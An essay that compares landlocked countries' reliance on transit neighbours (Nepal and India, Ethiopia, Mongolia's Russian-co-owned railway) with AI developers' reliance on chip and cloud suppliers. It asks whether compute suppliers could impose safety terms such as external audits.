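# Transit Dependence and Compute Dependence: Can Chip and Cloud Suppliers Set Safety Terms for AI Developers?

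## Landlocked states, compute suppliers and the argument that compares them

A landlocked developing country (LLDC) has no sea coast, so its overseas trade must cross another country. There are 32 LLDCs, with more than 600 million people in total, according to *UN Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Freedom of Transit* (2026), a notice from UN-OHRLLS, the United Nations office that works on their behalf. Sixteen are in Africa, ten in Asia, four in Europe and two in Latin America. Their average distance from the nearest port is 1,370 kilometres. They have about 7 per cent of the world's population but only 1.1 per cent of its merchandise exports, according to UNDP's *10 things you need to know about landlocked developing countries* (2025). UN-OHRLLS's *List of LLDCs* includes Ethiopia, Nepal, Bolivia and Mongolia. Russia owns half of Mongolia's railway.

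A landlocked country's trade passes through the territory, roads, railways or ports of another country, called a transit state. Depending on a transit state is a different handicap from being far from the sea. *The Challenges Facing Landlocked Developing Countries* (Faye, McArthur and colleagues, 2004) points out that parts of inland China, India and Russia lie farther from the coast than Azerbaijan or Moldova do. Those regions pay for the distance, but their goods can reach a port without crossing a foreign country. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that river trade stays small when it must pass through another nation's territory, because that nation can always obstruct it. Faye and colleagues add that obstruction need not be deliberate, since a landlocked country depends on its neighbour's infrastructure, political goodwill, internal peace and paperwork.

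The costs of being landlocked are large, though hard to separate from other causes of poverty. In Faye and colleagues' data, from around 2000, average income per person in landlocked countries was about 57 per cent of that in their coastal neighbours. Many landlocked countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, which has other troubles, so a worldwide average could mislead. Faye and colleagues therefore compared countries within regions. Outside southern Africa, they found no landlocked country whose human development exceeded the average for coastal countries in its region.

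A country can both depend on transit and provide it. Ethiopia is landlocked, yet it carries South Sudan's trade towards Djibouti, according to UN News' *Africa’s ‘land-linked’ economies poised to drive continent’s prosperity*.

### Compute and the companies that supply it

Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Training compute grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

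A chip supplier, such as Nvidia, sells AI chips. A cloud supplier, such as Amazon Web Services, fills data centres with chips and rents out the capacity. Both are compute suppliers. An AI developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, whether or not it owns the compute it uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent because data centres cost so much to build and large operators run them more cheaply. One arrangement can involve all three kinds of company. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents Nvidia chips in SpaceX's data centres, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report.

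These roles overlap even more than those of landlocked and transit states. SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, so it now trains its own model, Grok, while renting capacity to a competitor, Anthropic. Google also sells cloud capacity and trains its own models. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, a general essay by a physicist, warns that one company can be infrastructure provider, developer, investor and competitor of its own customers, which creates conflicts of interest. If SpaceX put a safety condition into its contract with Anthropic, one developer would be setting rules for a rival, and Anthropic would have reason to question the condition's purpose.

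Differences in ownership make a loose comparison with transit appealing. A developer that rents its data centres resembles a landlocked state, while one that owns them resembles an inland province that may be far from the port but controls the road. The comparison is loose because a developer that owns its data centres may still have to buy chips from another company.

### Chokepoint, leverage and safety term

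A chokepoint is a point of passage that users cannot easily avoid and that one party, or a few, can close. The Eritrean port of Assab was one for Ethiopia. Until 1997, three-quarters of Ethiopia's trade passed through Assab free of duty. Then war between the two countries restricted Ethiopia's access, and the trade moved to Djibouti, where Faye and colleagues found a poorly working railway and limited port facilities. A passage can therefore be a chokepoint even when there is another route, if that route is much worse. The move also left Ethiopia sending most of its trade through a single port again.

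Leverage is the ability to obtain terms from another party because refusing would harm that party more than agreeing. India is Nepal's only transit neighbour, and in 2001 and 2002 it placed significant restrictions on Nepal's trade while the two governments were negotiating a trade agreement. Faye and colleagues report an allegation that India did this to extract concessions. They do not establish India's motive or say what Nepal gave up, so the case illustrates how leverage would work but does not prove that it succeeded.

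People in the AI industry already talk about compute in these terms, though the subject is usually money. In November 2026 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that, if data centre capacity became scarce, SpaceX could cancel its agreement with Anthropic at 90 days' notice and offer the same capacity again at two or three times the price, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). (Neither company can give that notice before January 2027, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, worked out from Anthropic's filing.)

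A safety term is a contract condition on how a developer tests, secures, trains or releases its models. A cloud supplier might require its customer to hire an outside safety auditor, for instance. Developers have already agreed to hire such auditors, but as part of a pledge to a government rather than a supply contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for completing the audits. Nvidia signed the pledge but did not make it a condition of buying its chips, and no published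 supply contract appears to contain such a condition.

### The argument under test

If India could press Nepal for trade concessions by restricting its trade, perhaps a chip or cloud supplier could press a developer for safety terms by threatening its compute. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. AI developers need compute that few suppliers control.
2. Developers cannot readily replace a supplier.
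3. A supplier can withhold access at a cost it would bear.
4. Suppliers want safer practice.
5. Suppliers can write safety terms and check that developers keep them.
6. Law and governments allow suppliers to impose such terms.

Therefore, compute suppliers can obtain safety terms from AI developers.

Premises 1 to 3 together describe leverage. A supplier with leverage could still use it to charge a higher price, so the argument needs premise 4. Without premise 5 a developer could sign and then ignore the term, and without premise 6 a court or a ministry could strike it out.

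The premises also depend on one another. If only one cloud supplier cares about safety, a developer that dislikes its terms can move to a less demanding competitor, so premise 2 has to hold for that supplier. If it does not, suppliers would have to make the same demand together, and competition law examines agreements of that kind between competitors. The argument therefore relies more on premise 6 when premise 2 is weak.

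The list does not specify how demanding a safety term may be. Hiring an auditor costs a developer little compared with losing its data centres, but delaying a model for a year might cost it more than switching suppliers. A supplier could therefore have ample leverage to require an audit but not enough to impose the delay.

No published work appears to compare landlocked states with AI developers, so the argument is best read as a hypothesis. The ideas behind it are older. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can turn a smaller partner's dependence on trade into political power. In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states with authority over the central nodes of economic networks can shut adversaries out. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study of the AI supply chain, draws on both.

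The closest work on compute considers legal duties rather than bargaining. Heim and colleagues want governments to require cloud companies to keep records, verify what their customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules. They compare cloud companies to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and to banks, which must act against illicit flows of money. Under that scheme, a cloud supplier would not have to want safer AI itself, because the law would compel it to act. Premise 4 is therefore unnecessary, and premise 6, which in the bargaining argument needs only legal permission, becomes a legal requirement.

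Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to the idea of leverage. They suggest that restricting access to compute might encourage adherence to certain norms, and they list drawbacks: more geopolitical tension, the loss of beneficial uses, more power for whoever holds the compute, and a stronger incentive for others to produce their own. The last drawback matters most for the bargaining argument, because a supplier that uses its leverage gives its customers a reason to stop depending on it. Premise 2 could therefore be true when a supplier first makes a demand and false a few years later.

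### Where evidence about transit applies

The study of transit dependence bears on premises 1, 2, 3 and 6. It has little to offer on the other two.

For premise 1, the transit question is how many routes a country has and who controls them. Economists measure a similar kind of concentration in markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share. A market with only one firm scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. Akimitsu scores cloud platforms at 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal firms and below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip, scores 8,100 because one firm does close to 90 per cent of it. The machines that print the most advanced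 chips score 10,000.

"Few suppliers" therefore describes some layers much better than others, and the most concentrated layers Akimitsu measures belong to companies that deal with chip makers, not with AI developers. A developer depends on those companies indirectly, much as a country whose neighbour is also landlocked depends on a port two borders away. Akimitsu also repeats economists' warning that market concentration is only a first indication of market power and does not establish it alone, and so relies on the additional claim that these inputs have few or no ready substitutes.

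That further claim belongs to premise 2. For transit, there is a record of what happened when countries had to find another route, including Ethiopia's move to Djibouti. For compute, the relevant costs are those of moving work between suppliers. Marciniak notes that European competition authorities have identified switching costs as a possible source of lock-in for cloud customers, but also that smaller models, openly released models and rented capacity lower some of the barriers facing new firms.

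Premise 3 concerns the party that cuts off access. A transit state that blocks its neighbour's cargo loses fees and trade of its own, so past blockades are evidence of how much loss governments will accept. India blockaded Nepal in 1990, about a decade before the restrictions of 2001 and 2002. Applying this evidence to companies requires care. A government may accept an economic loss for a political aim, whereas a cloud supplier would have to explain the lost revenue to its shareholders. But during a shortage, a supplier might rent the same chips to another customer within weeks, while a transit state cannot replace its neighbour's trade in this way.

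On premise 6, landlocked states have a right of transit under Article 125 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The same article leaves them to agree on the practical arrangements with the transit state, and Faye and colleagues conclude that relations between the two countries determine access in practice. The UN panel appointed in September 2026 is to examine how existing transit law works and where states fail to apply it. The equivalent question for compute is whether any law entitles a developer to chips or cloud services, or limits the conditions a supplier may attach to them.

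Premises 4 and 5 need evidence from the AI industry. India's aims in a trade negotiation with Nepal don't show whether Nvidia or Amazon wants its customers to test their models more carefully. Checking compliance is also different for a cloud supplier than for a customs officer, who can open a container. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a cloud supplier could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute the job had used, but could not yet confirm that the customer had run a particular safety test without direct access to the customer's code and data.

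## Four ways landlocked states depend on their neighbours

Faye and colleagues distinguish four kinds of dependence, on a neighbour's infrastructure, political goodwill, internal peace and paperwork. All four raise the cost of trade, but much of the harm is unintended, which limits the neighbour's leverage. A government can offer to reopen a border it has closed in return for something, but it cannot offer to restore a main railway it has lost to a civil war, however badly the landlocked state needs the trains.

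### Bad roads, civil wars and paperwork

Landlocked states depend on their neighbours' infrastructure to reach the sea. Around 2000, Burundi had fairly good roads, but its most direct route to the sea, through Tanzania to Dar es Salaam, was so poor that most traffic took a longer one to Mombasa in Kenya. When the Mombasa route closed for political reasons in the 1990s, traders went to Durban in South Africa by way of Lake Tanganyika, travelling nearly 4,500 kilometres and crossing several borders. Burundi could not have solved this by spending more on its own roads, because the Tanzanian roads would still have been bad. The Central African Republic had two unreliable routes. Rain often made Cameroon's roads impassable, and the river through the Democratic Republic of Congo was too low in the dry season. High transport costs are hardest on countries that export cheap, heavy goods, because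 freight makes up more of the price.

Civil war in a transit state can close a good route. In normal times, 95 per cent of Malawi's freight passed through the Mozambican ports of Beira and Nacala, but Mozambique's civil war forced shippers to use Durban and Dar es Salaam instead. Land transport to those ports cost more than twice as much and took six or seven days instead of three or four. Freight and insurance rose from 20 per cent of Malawi's import bill in the early 1980s to 40 per cent later in the decade. Rerouting cost an estimated US$50–80 million a year, or 4–6 per cent of GDP. Faye and colleagues took these figures from a 1995 World Bank appraisal of a project to restructure Malawi's railways. They do not explain how the Bank separated the cost of rerouting from Malawi's other troubles in those years, so the range is best read as an order of magnitude.

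Having several neighbours helps a landlocked state only if their transit routes aren't all disrupted at around the same time. Mali had many possible routes to the coast, but every one of its coastal neighbours went through violent civil conflict within about a decade. Burkina Faso had to redirect much of its trade twice, first because of a crisis in Togo and then because of one in Côte d'Ivoire, which had carried more than 80 per cent of Burkina Faso's trade.

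Paperwork harms traders mainly by causing delays. Traders often mind unpredictable delays more than fees, because they must hold large stocks to be sure of meeting their contracts. A rail journey from Kampala in Uganda to Mombasa took between 14 and 21 days, so exporters often could not book a ship in advance. Landlocked countries caused some of the delays themselves. Goods could wait two weeks at Cameroon's border with the Central African Republic, often for information from Bangui, the Central African Republic's capital. Burkina Faso reserved two-thirds of its transit freight for Burkinabe trucks, so cargo sat at the port even when foreign drivers were waiting to take it.

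Deliberate pressure falls mostly under political relations, but political disruptions can have other motives. The Democratic Republic of Congo closed its border with the Central African Republic to stop the flow of arms and keep its neighbour out of a war, and trade suffered. Bolivians themselves delayed a plan that might have doubled their country's exports by protesting against exporting gas through Chile, which had taken Bolivia's coast in a nineteenth-century war. Russia and Ukraine are a closer example of deliberate pressure. Several former Soviet republics depended on their transport links, and Faye and colleagues report, without giving details, that the two governments were said to use this for political leverage.

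The four kinds of dependence describe how a landlocked state's trade can be disrupted, but they don't show whether its neighbour intended the disruption. A government that wants to put pressure on its neighbour can close the border openly, or it can let its customs officers work slowly and blame the paperwork.

### What the cost figures can support

To compare costs across regions, Faye and colleagues divided each country's transport and insurance costs by the value of its exports. A ratio of 0.20 means 20 cents of transport and insurance for every dollar of exports. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank published the data in 2001 and 2002.

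| Region | Coastal countries | Landlocked countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Southern Africa | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Western Africa | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Eastern Africa | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Latin America | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Landlocked countries had the higher ratio in five of the six regions, and in most of them it was nearly double or more. But some of the averages depend heavily on one or two countries. Malawi's ratio was 0.55, the highest in the data, and without it the landlocked average for southern Africa falls to about 0.12 and the gap disappears. The Asian landlocked average includes only Nepal and Laos. Nepal sells mostly to India, and Laos to Thailand and Vietnam, so fewer of their exports cross an ocean, and their low ratio is weak evidence of what it costs them to reach one. The ratio also depends on what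 a country sells, since a truckload of diamonds can cost the same to move as a truckload of maize but is worth far more.

Faye and colleagues accurately describe their work as "a simple descriptive framework". They compare averages but do not estimate how a landlocked country would have fared with a coast, or how much of the gap comes from borders and how much from distance, war or bad government.

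Newer estimates all show that landlocked countries face higher costs, but the gap ranges from about 30 to 75 per cent depending on the cost measured and the countries compared. The United Nations' *Quantifying Logistics Costs of Landlocked Developing Countries* measures dollars per ton, which avoids the problem of comparing diamonds with maize. It finds that landlocked countries pay 63 per cent more than developing transit states to export a ton of goods and 75 per cent more to import one. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated in a 2025 report that transport costs for farm and manufactured goods were about 30 per cent higher than in coastal developing countries. Trade costs, a broader measure, are 1.4 times those of coastal countries, according to an UNCTAD estimate reported by UN News (2025). Compared with the world average, transport costs are 50 per cent higher according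 to UNCTAD (2025), and trade costs are up to 74 per cent higher according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership. Like the older figures, these compare groups of countries and so do not isolate the effect of having no coast.

### Nepal and Bhutan

Dependence alone does not determine how a transit country treats its landlocked neighbours. India is the only transit neighbour of both Nepal and Bhutan, because the Himalayas block the way north, and both trade mainly with India. They also had the same human development score, 0.49, in Faye and colleagues' data. Yet India let Bhutan's own customs agency handle Bhutanese goods crossing Indian territory, which spared Bhutan nearly all the usual paperwork. Nepal had frequent disputes with India over transit, and India usually had more influence over how they ended.

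Faye and colleagues offer two reasons for Bhutan's better treatment: its close relations with India and its very small volume of transit trade. If close relations explain the difference, Nepal could have improved its access by improving its own relations with India. If the small volume explains it, India gave up almost nothing by favouring Bhutan and might not have offered Nepal the same treatment on any terms.

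Bhutan may also have received easy access because it avoided doing things India disliked. In 1989, Nepalis regarded Bhutan's king as an Indian vassal, according to *India squeezes Nepal*, Republica's reprint of a New York Times report from that April. A rival's opinion proves little about Bhutan. But if it was even partly right, the border stayed open because Bhutan yielded to India's leverage before India had to close it. A count of blockades would then miss the cases where leverage was most effective. The comparison cannot settle which explanation is correct, but it does show that two countries can be equally dependent on the same neighbour and live under very different terms.

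Bhutan also exported more per person, about $179 in 2000 against Nepal's $57. Most of Bhutan's exports went to India and needed no onward transit, so its customs privileges can explain little of the difference.

### India's restrictions on Nepal in 1989 and 1990

The blockade that Faye and colleagues date to 1990 began on 23 March 1989, after a dispute over how to renew trade and transit agreements from 1978. The New York Times report says India closed 19 of 21 border crossings, while the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) says it closed 11 of 13 transit points. IDSA's *Nepal-China Transit Agreement*, from an Indian defence research institute, says India left four of 21 trading posts open, two of them for transit. Agreements on petroleum and coal also expired at the end of March. Kathmandu's streets emptied of cars, and people cut down protected trees for cooking fuel.

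India wanted one treaty to cover both trade and transit. Nepal wanted two, so that its access to the sea would not depend on its trade relations with India. India also objected to Nepali tariffs on Indian goods and to work permits for Indians, which it said violated a 1950 friendship treaty, and it resented Nepal's purchase of Chinese anti-aircraft guns in August 1988. Almost everyone in Kathmandu thought the trade dispute was a pretext. Nepal's government said the guns were purely defensive, but several Nepali officials privately admitted that buying them was a signal to India, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trade Dispute With India Brings Economic Crisis*.

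Indian officials in 1989 blamed Nepal's refusal to compromise. But in December 2015 a later Indian foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj, told opposition members that their party had "openly imposed" a blockade on Nepal, though she gave its starting year as 1986, according to Nepali Times' *Nepal in Rajya Sabha*.

In 1990 a mass movement brought down Nepal's panchayat system, under which the royal family dominated a government without parties. Faye and colleagues cite a judgement by the Economist Intelligence Unit that the blockade was a major cause, but it was not the only one. Nepalis who opposed Indian pressure in April 1989 were also complaining that their own government had failed to develop the country or give them democratic rights. India had not demanded democracy when it closed the crossings. *Relations with Nepal* (1990), from the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, records that in March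 1990, with the movement under way, foreign minister I. K. Gujral expressed sympathy for it but promised not to interfere. One member asked him whether India had conceded all of Nepal's conditions and received nothing in return.

India and Nepal both had new prime ministers when they settled in June 1990. They agreed to restore the arrangements of April 1987 from 1 July and to reopen the closed crossings, according to *Indisch-nepalischer Vertrag*, a German report from that year. In October 1988, before the closure, Nepal had asked India to waive basic customs duty on goods with at least 70 per cent Indian or Nepali content, instead of 80 per cent. The 1990 agreement went further and lowered the threshold to 65 per cent, according to an article in the Sikh Heritage Education (1990) newspaper archive.

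In December 1991 India signed separate trade and transit treaties with Nepal, as Nepal had wanted all along. At the signing, Nepal declared that it would no longer depend on China for its security, according to another article in the Sikh Heritage Education archive. India therefore conceded the separate treaties and received a concession on China. It is hard to say whether the closure led to that concession, because a different Nepali government made the declaration, almost a year and a half after the crossings reopened, as part of a package that also covered water and terrorism.

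### The blockade of 2015 and 2016

Nepal adopted a new constitution on 20 September 2015, five months after the first of two earthquakes that killed about 9,000 people. Madhesis, who live in the southern plains and have family ties across the Indian border, objected that its provincial boundaries, electoral rules and weaker quotas would reduce their influence. India had urged Nepal's leaders to negotiate with them first. Within days of the adoption, Madhesi parties announced a blockade of the border. It lasted 135 days, according to International Crisis Group's *Nepal's Divisive New Constitution* (2016).

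India denied responsibility. Swaraj told parliament on 3 December that "there is no blockade by India", according to the full text of her statement in The Himalayan Times' *India's Swaraj seeks support from House as Rajya Sabha debates Nepal crisis*. She said that Nepali protesters were obstructing traffic on Nepal's side, where India could not intervene, and that several hundred trucks a day were still using other crossings. The foreign ministry had given daily counts to support this, including 748 vehicles on 30 October and 271 on 3 November, according to Business Standard's *India says no blockade of cargo vehicles to Nepal*. Those figures show that trade had not stopped but had fallen by almost two-thirds within five days.

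International Crisis Group interviewed people on both sides of the border and concluded that India appeared to have instigated the blockade, although Madhesi groups quickly claimed it. Protesters did occupy the bridge at the busiest crossing. On the Indian side, officials worked slowly, added new customs complications or were suddenly absent. IDSA concedes that Indian inaction made the disruption worse. Both India's flat denial and the claim that it simply shut the border are therefore hard to accept. India applied political pressure partly through border administration, which allowed it to deny doing so.

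Nepal imported nearly all its fuel from India and could store no more than twenty days' supply. At the worst point of the blockade, petrol sold on the black market for five times the official price. The World Bank had cut its growth forecast for Nepal to 4.5 per cent after the earthquakes, and cut it again to 1.7 per cent during the blockade.

Accounts also differ on what India wanted in return. Republica's *7 amendments India wants in Nepal's constitution* relayed an Indian newspaper's claim that India had sent Nepali leaders a list of seven changes. India called the claim incorrect the same day, according to The Himalayan Times' *India hasn't handed over list for constitutional amendments to Nepal* (2015). The Himalayan Times' *7-point proposal put forth by Madhesi parties* (2015) reported that a Madhesi leader said the next day that the list was the Madhesi parties' own.

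In January 2016 Nepal's parliament passed two amendments, one on drawing constituencies and one on inclusion in state bodies. The inclusion amendment met a key Madhesi demand for reserved public jobs, according to the Indian news site Scroll.in. Provincial boundaries, one of the protesters' main grievances, did not change. India called the amendments "positive developments", according to *India says amendment 'positive'* in Nepali Times, but Madhesi parties rejected them as inadequate.

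The timing makes it doubtful that the blockade brought about these changes. By Swaraj's own account, Nepal's cabinet had approved both amendments on 2 October, little more than a week after the blockade began. Nepali politicians who had favoured negotiation were pushing for them, and by then more than 40 people had died in the protests. After that, nearly four months of shortages produced no further concession on boundaries. The pressure may even have hardened the government's position. Party insiders told International Crisis Group that the government felt unable to give in to a blockade it described as Indian. India's sympathy for the blockade was fading by January, partly because of criticism at home. In February traders from both countries drove the remaining protesters from their camps.

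Both episodes show that a transit state can do great damage to its neighbour at short notice. That damage can win partial concessions from the neighbour's government on matters where people inside the country are already pushing for the same change, but neither episode shows a transit state dictating its neighbour's internal policy.

### Ways out

The 2015 blockade led Nepal to look for another supplier and another route. That October, China agreed to give it 1.3 million litres of petroleum, which ended India's decades-old monopoly on fuel sales, according to *Sino-Nepalese Relations*. A transit agreement followed in March 2016, and by September 2018 China had agreed to open four seaports and three inland ports to Nepali trade. The nearest seaport is 3,950 kilometres away, landslides block the road on the Nepali side, and traders told reporters that they did not regard the route through China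 as a real alternative. Nepal's best new route still ran through India. In February 2016 India opened the port of Visakhapatnam to Nepali cargo, and containers from south-eastern China could then reach Nepal in about 22 days instead of the 45 it took through Kolkata, and at half the freight rate.

Years later, ORF, an Indian think tank, still described Nepal as relying exclusively on India for transit. Even so, IDSA expected the Chinese agreement to strengthen Nepal's position in negotiations with India. A poor alternative can help somewhat in bargaining even if hardly anyone uses it.

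Ethiopia found a more practical replacement when it moved its trade from Assab, in hostile Eritrea, to Djibouti. It had lost its own coast when Eritrea split away in 1991, and civil war, poor roads and bad relations made its other possible route, through Somalia, unusable. The switch to Djibouti was quick, but the route became good only much later, when railway improvements cut freight times from 72 hours to 12, according to UN News.

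Botswana sent its most valuable export, diamonds, by air instead of by road. Diamonds made up 84 per cent of its exports by value, and they are worth so much for their weight that air freight adds little to their price. Few countries have a product like that, and Botswana must still bring in fuel and grain by land. More landlocked countries could sell digital services, which need no port, but they would still rely on coastal neighbours for access to undersea cables. An official of the UN's telecommunications agency told reporters in 2025 that a country with two borders to cross needs good relations with its neighbours just to communicate.

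### Possible counterparts in compute

Each form of dependence has a rough equivalent for an AI developer that rents or buys its compute:

- Infrastructure corresponds to the supplier's data centres, electricity and chip output. A shortage slows the developer even if nobody intends it.
- Political relations correspond to commercial relations with the supplier, which may also be a competitor.
- Peace in the transit state corresponds to the supplier's own stability, which a war near a chip factory or a bankruptcy could end.
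- Administrative practices correspond to export licences, customer checks and queues for capacity. As at Nepal's border, it may be hard to tell an ordinary delay from a deliberate one.

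## Russia's half-share in Mongolia's railway

Mongolia's only neighbours are Russia and China, so it depends on their goodwill for every overland route abroad. Russia also owns half of the company that runs Mongolia's main railway, so Mongolia depends on it for shared infrastructure too. This gives Russia power inside Mongolia, whereas India's power over Nepal comes from the border between them.

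### The Ulaanbaatar Railway

Mongolia and the Soviet Union founded the Ulaanbaatar Railway in 1949, and each took half of the shares. Its main line runs 1,110 kilometres from the Russian border, where it joins the Trans-Siberian Railway, through the capital, Ulaanbaatar, to Zamiin-Uud on the Chinese border. Trains began crossing into China in 1956. Russia took over the Soviet shares after the Soviet Union collapsed, according to CAREC's *Railway Sector Assessment for Mongolia* (2021), a study for an economic cooperation programme of eleven Asian countries. The state company Russian Railways has managed those shares since 2009, according to Interfax's *Монголия построила дополнительный участок нового ж/д въезда в Улан-Батор* (2026).

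Mongolia could not easily do without the line. The corridor along it produces more than three-quarters of the country's GDP, and the line's main loads include minerals going to China and petroleum coming from Russia. The joint company carries about 70 per cent of Mongolia's freight, measured by weight times distance, and more than 90 per cent of its rail traffic, according to www1.ru's *Russia and Mongolia Launch Strategic Locomotive Depot in Zamin-Uud* (2026).

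The track has the Russian gauge, with rails 1,520 millimetres apart, while Chinese rails are 1,435 millimetres apart, so a Mongolian wagon can roll on into Russia but not into China. At the Chinese border, workers must either move the cargo into other wagons or lift each wagon and change its wheels. Mongolia has a reloading centre at Zamiin-Uud.

By 2019 the railway was in poor condition. CAREC found that 191 of its 442 bridges were past their economic life and that about 60 per cent of its wagons were at least 26 years old. Trains averaged 41.6 kilometres an hour, down from 45.8 in 2015. About a fifth of the wagons were leased from Russia. The company planned to more than double its capacity by 2030 at a cost of $3.2 billion, to be funded partly by equal contributions from both owners, but they had failed to agree on financing in the past. CAREC calls the ownership "an imperfect arrangement",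 because both governments bring national interests to the company and equal shares make their disputes hard to settle.

Shared ownership and government policy both contributed to the neglect. Mongolia's government kept the charges for carrying household coal, food and building materials well below cost, and it expected the company to manage without a subsidy. The railway would have struggled to replace its bridges under those rules, whoever owned it.

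### Ownership, route and gauge

Russia and Mongolia each own half of the railway, so neither can outvote the other. Russia can block a loan, a new branch line or an audit, but it cannot order one if Mongolia objects. Mongolia has the same veto, but it also makes the laws that the railway must obey, including those on prices, which gives it more power than its half-share suggests.

Coastal countries control Mongolia's route to the sea, a power separate from ownership of the railway. Most of Mongolia's overseas cargo travels down the Ulaanbaatar Railway and then across China to the port of Tianjin. China can stop this cargo at the border without owning any part of the joint company. Russia has Pacific ports too, but the distance could make them too expensive for a cheap, heavy product such as coal.

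In 2014 China agreed to let Mongolian exports use six of its seaports and to cut its rail charges for Mongolian goods by 40 per cent. The two governments also agreed that two-thirds of Mongolian cargo on Chinese railways would go to buyers in China and one-third to other countries (Campi 2014, *Transforming Mongolia-Russia-China Relations*). China could therefore influence who bought Mongolia's goods as well as what Mongolia paid to transport them. China was already the main customer, with 89 per cent of Mongolia's foreign trade in 2013, and access to more seaports does little for a mine that sells only to Chinese buyers.

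The gauge favours Russia without anyone having to enforce it. Every wagon that reaches the Chinese border loses time there, even when relations with China are excellent. Mongolia can choose the Chinese gauge for a new line, but trains from that line could not run on the rest of its network. This disadvantage grows as Mongolia builds more Russian-gauge track.

These powers can be separate for an AI developer too. A cloud supplier can cut off a developer's capacity without owning any of its shares. A developer whose software is written for one company's chips may find it expensive to switch to another's, even if nobody has made a threat. A supplier that holds shares in a developer has a veto only if those shares carry enough votes or special rights.

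### An American grant with an audit condition

The best-documented case of the Russian veto in Mongolia involved a US grant for the railway. In October 2007 the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency that gives development grants, signed a five-year agreement, or compact, with Mongolia worth $284.9 million. It set aside up to $188.3 million to modernise freight rail. MCC would release the rail money only if the railway's Russian partners met transparency conditions, according to MCC's *Closed Compact Report* (2015). In particular, the joint company had to let auditors examine its books.

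The compact took effect in September 2008. In January 2009 an Armenian accounting firm, Grant Thornton Amyot, announced that it would help with the audit, which was to cover 2007 to 2011, according to ARKA's *Armenia to help Mongolia in financial audit of UBTZ* (2009). But on 27 April 2009 Mongolia notified MCC that it wanted to end the rail project and spend the money on other things. MCC's board approved the change that December, and the two sides signed an amendment on 21 and 22 January 2010.

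The compact's deadline put pressure on Mongolia because MCC gives a fixed sum for five years and takes back whatever the country has not spent. Seven months had already passed when Mongolia gave up on the rail project, and a modern railway takes years to build. Anyone who wanted to keep the auditors out only had to withhold consent until Mongolia could wait no longer.

### Who stopped the audit

Official documents establish the condition, Mongolia's withdrawal and the new uses of the money. MCC's *Amendment to Millennium Challenge Compact*, which both sides signed, records the notice of 27 April but gives no reason for it. The 2015 report attributes the withdrawal to "an inability to fulfill those conditions", meaning the conditions for the Russian partners, but does not specify who refused what or whether the company's board ever voted.

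The claim that Russian members of the railway's board refused to allow the audit comes from a debate in Mongolia's parliament, reported by News.MN. The committees on the economy and the budget met on 19 January 2010 to discuss the amendment, two days before Mongolia's finance minister signed it. A speaker named T. Ochirkhuu told them that the Russian members had refused despite the government's repeated pleas. He said the outcome was contrary to the interests of both the Mongolian government and the American programme.

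Kh. Battulga, the transport minister and later Mongolia's president, gave the committees a different explanation. He said that parliament's original decision had been doubtful because the grant was meant for developing countries, not for a joint venture. This is hard to reconcile with the compact, because MCC knew that Russia owned half of the railway and stated this in its audit condition. But Battulga also said that his ministry had proposed spending all the money on roads, so at least one part of the government had little reason to fight for the audit.

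Other speakers held their own government responsible. Ts. Bayarsaikhan asked how the government could change a parliamentary decision by itself, and S. Byambatsogt asked whether it was powerless to control the company. R. Rash called the grant an excellent opportunity and blamed the government for failing to persuade the other side. These complaints are compatible with Ochirkhuu's account, since Russian board members may have refused the audit and Mongolia's government may also have given in too easily.

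Two other publications blame Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Mongolia and U.S. Policy*, a briefing for the US Congress, says that Mongolia "reportedly" asked for the change because of Russian objections, though it dates the request to June 2009. The Mongolian Mining Journal's *Mongolia’s rationale behind accepting Russia as a dominant partner* says that Russia used its half-share to "practically block" the renovation. The first repeats a report and the second is a commentary, so neither adds a first-hand account of what happened on the board.

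A Russian refusal is still the most likely explanation, because it fits the official finding that the Russian partners' conditions were not met. Russia's motive is much less certain. Its representatives may have wanted to keep an American agency away from a strategic railway or to hide something in the accounts. They may also have objected to a condition that the United States and Mongolia had agreed on without them.

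### What the veto stopped and what it didn't

Mongolia lost the rail project but kept most of the money. MCC moved about $180 million to other projects, two of them new. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars, taken from MCC's project totals.

| Project | Planned in 2007 | Spent by the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rail | up to 188.3 | project ended |
| North–south road | none | 74.8 |
| Vocational education | 25.5 | 49.3 |
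| Health | 17.0 | 41.9 |
| Energy and environment | none | 40.4 |
| Property rights | 23.1 | 28.5 |

(The same report says elsewhere that health gained about $8 million and property rights about $25 million. Its own totals show nearly the opposite.)

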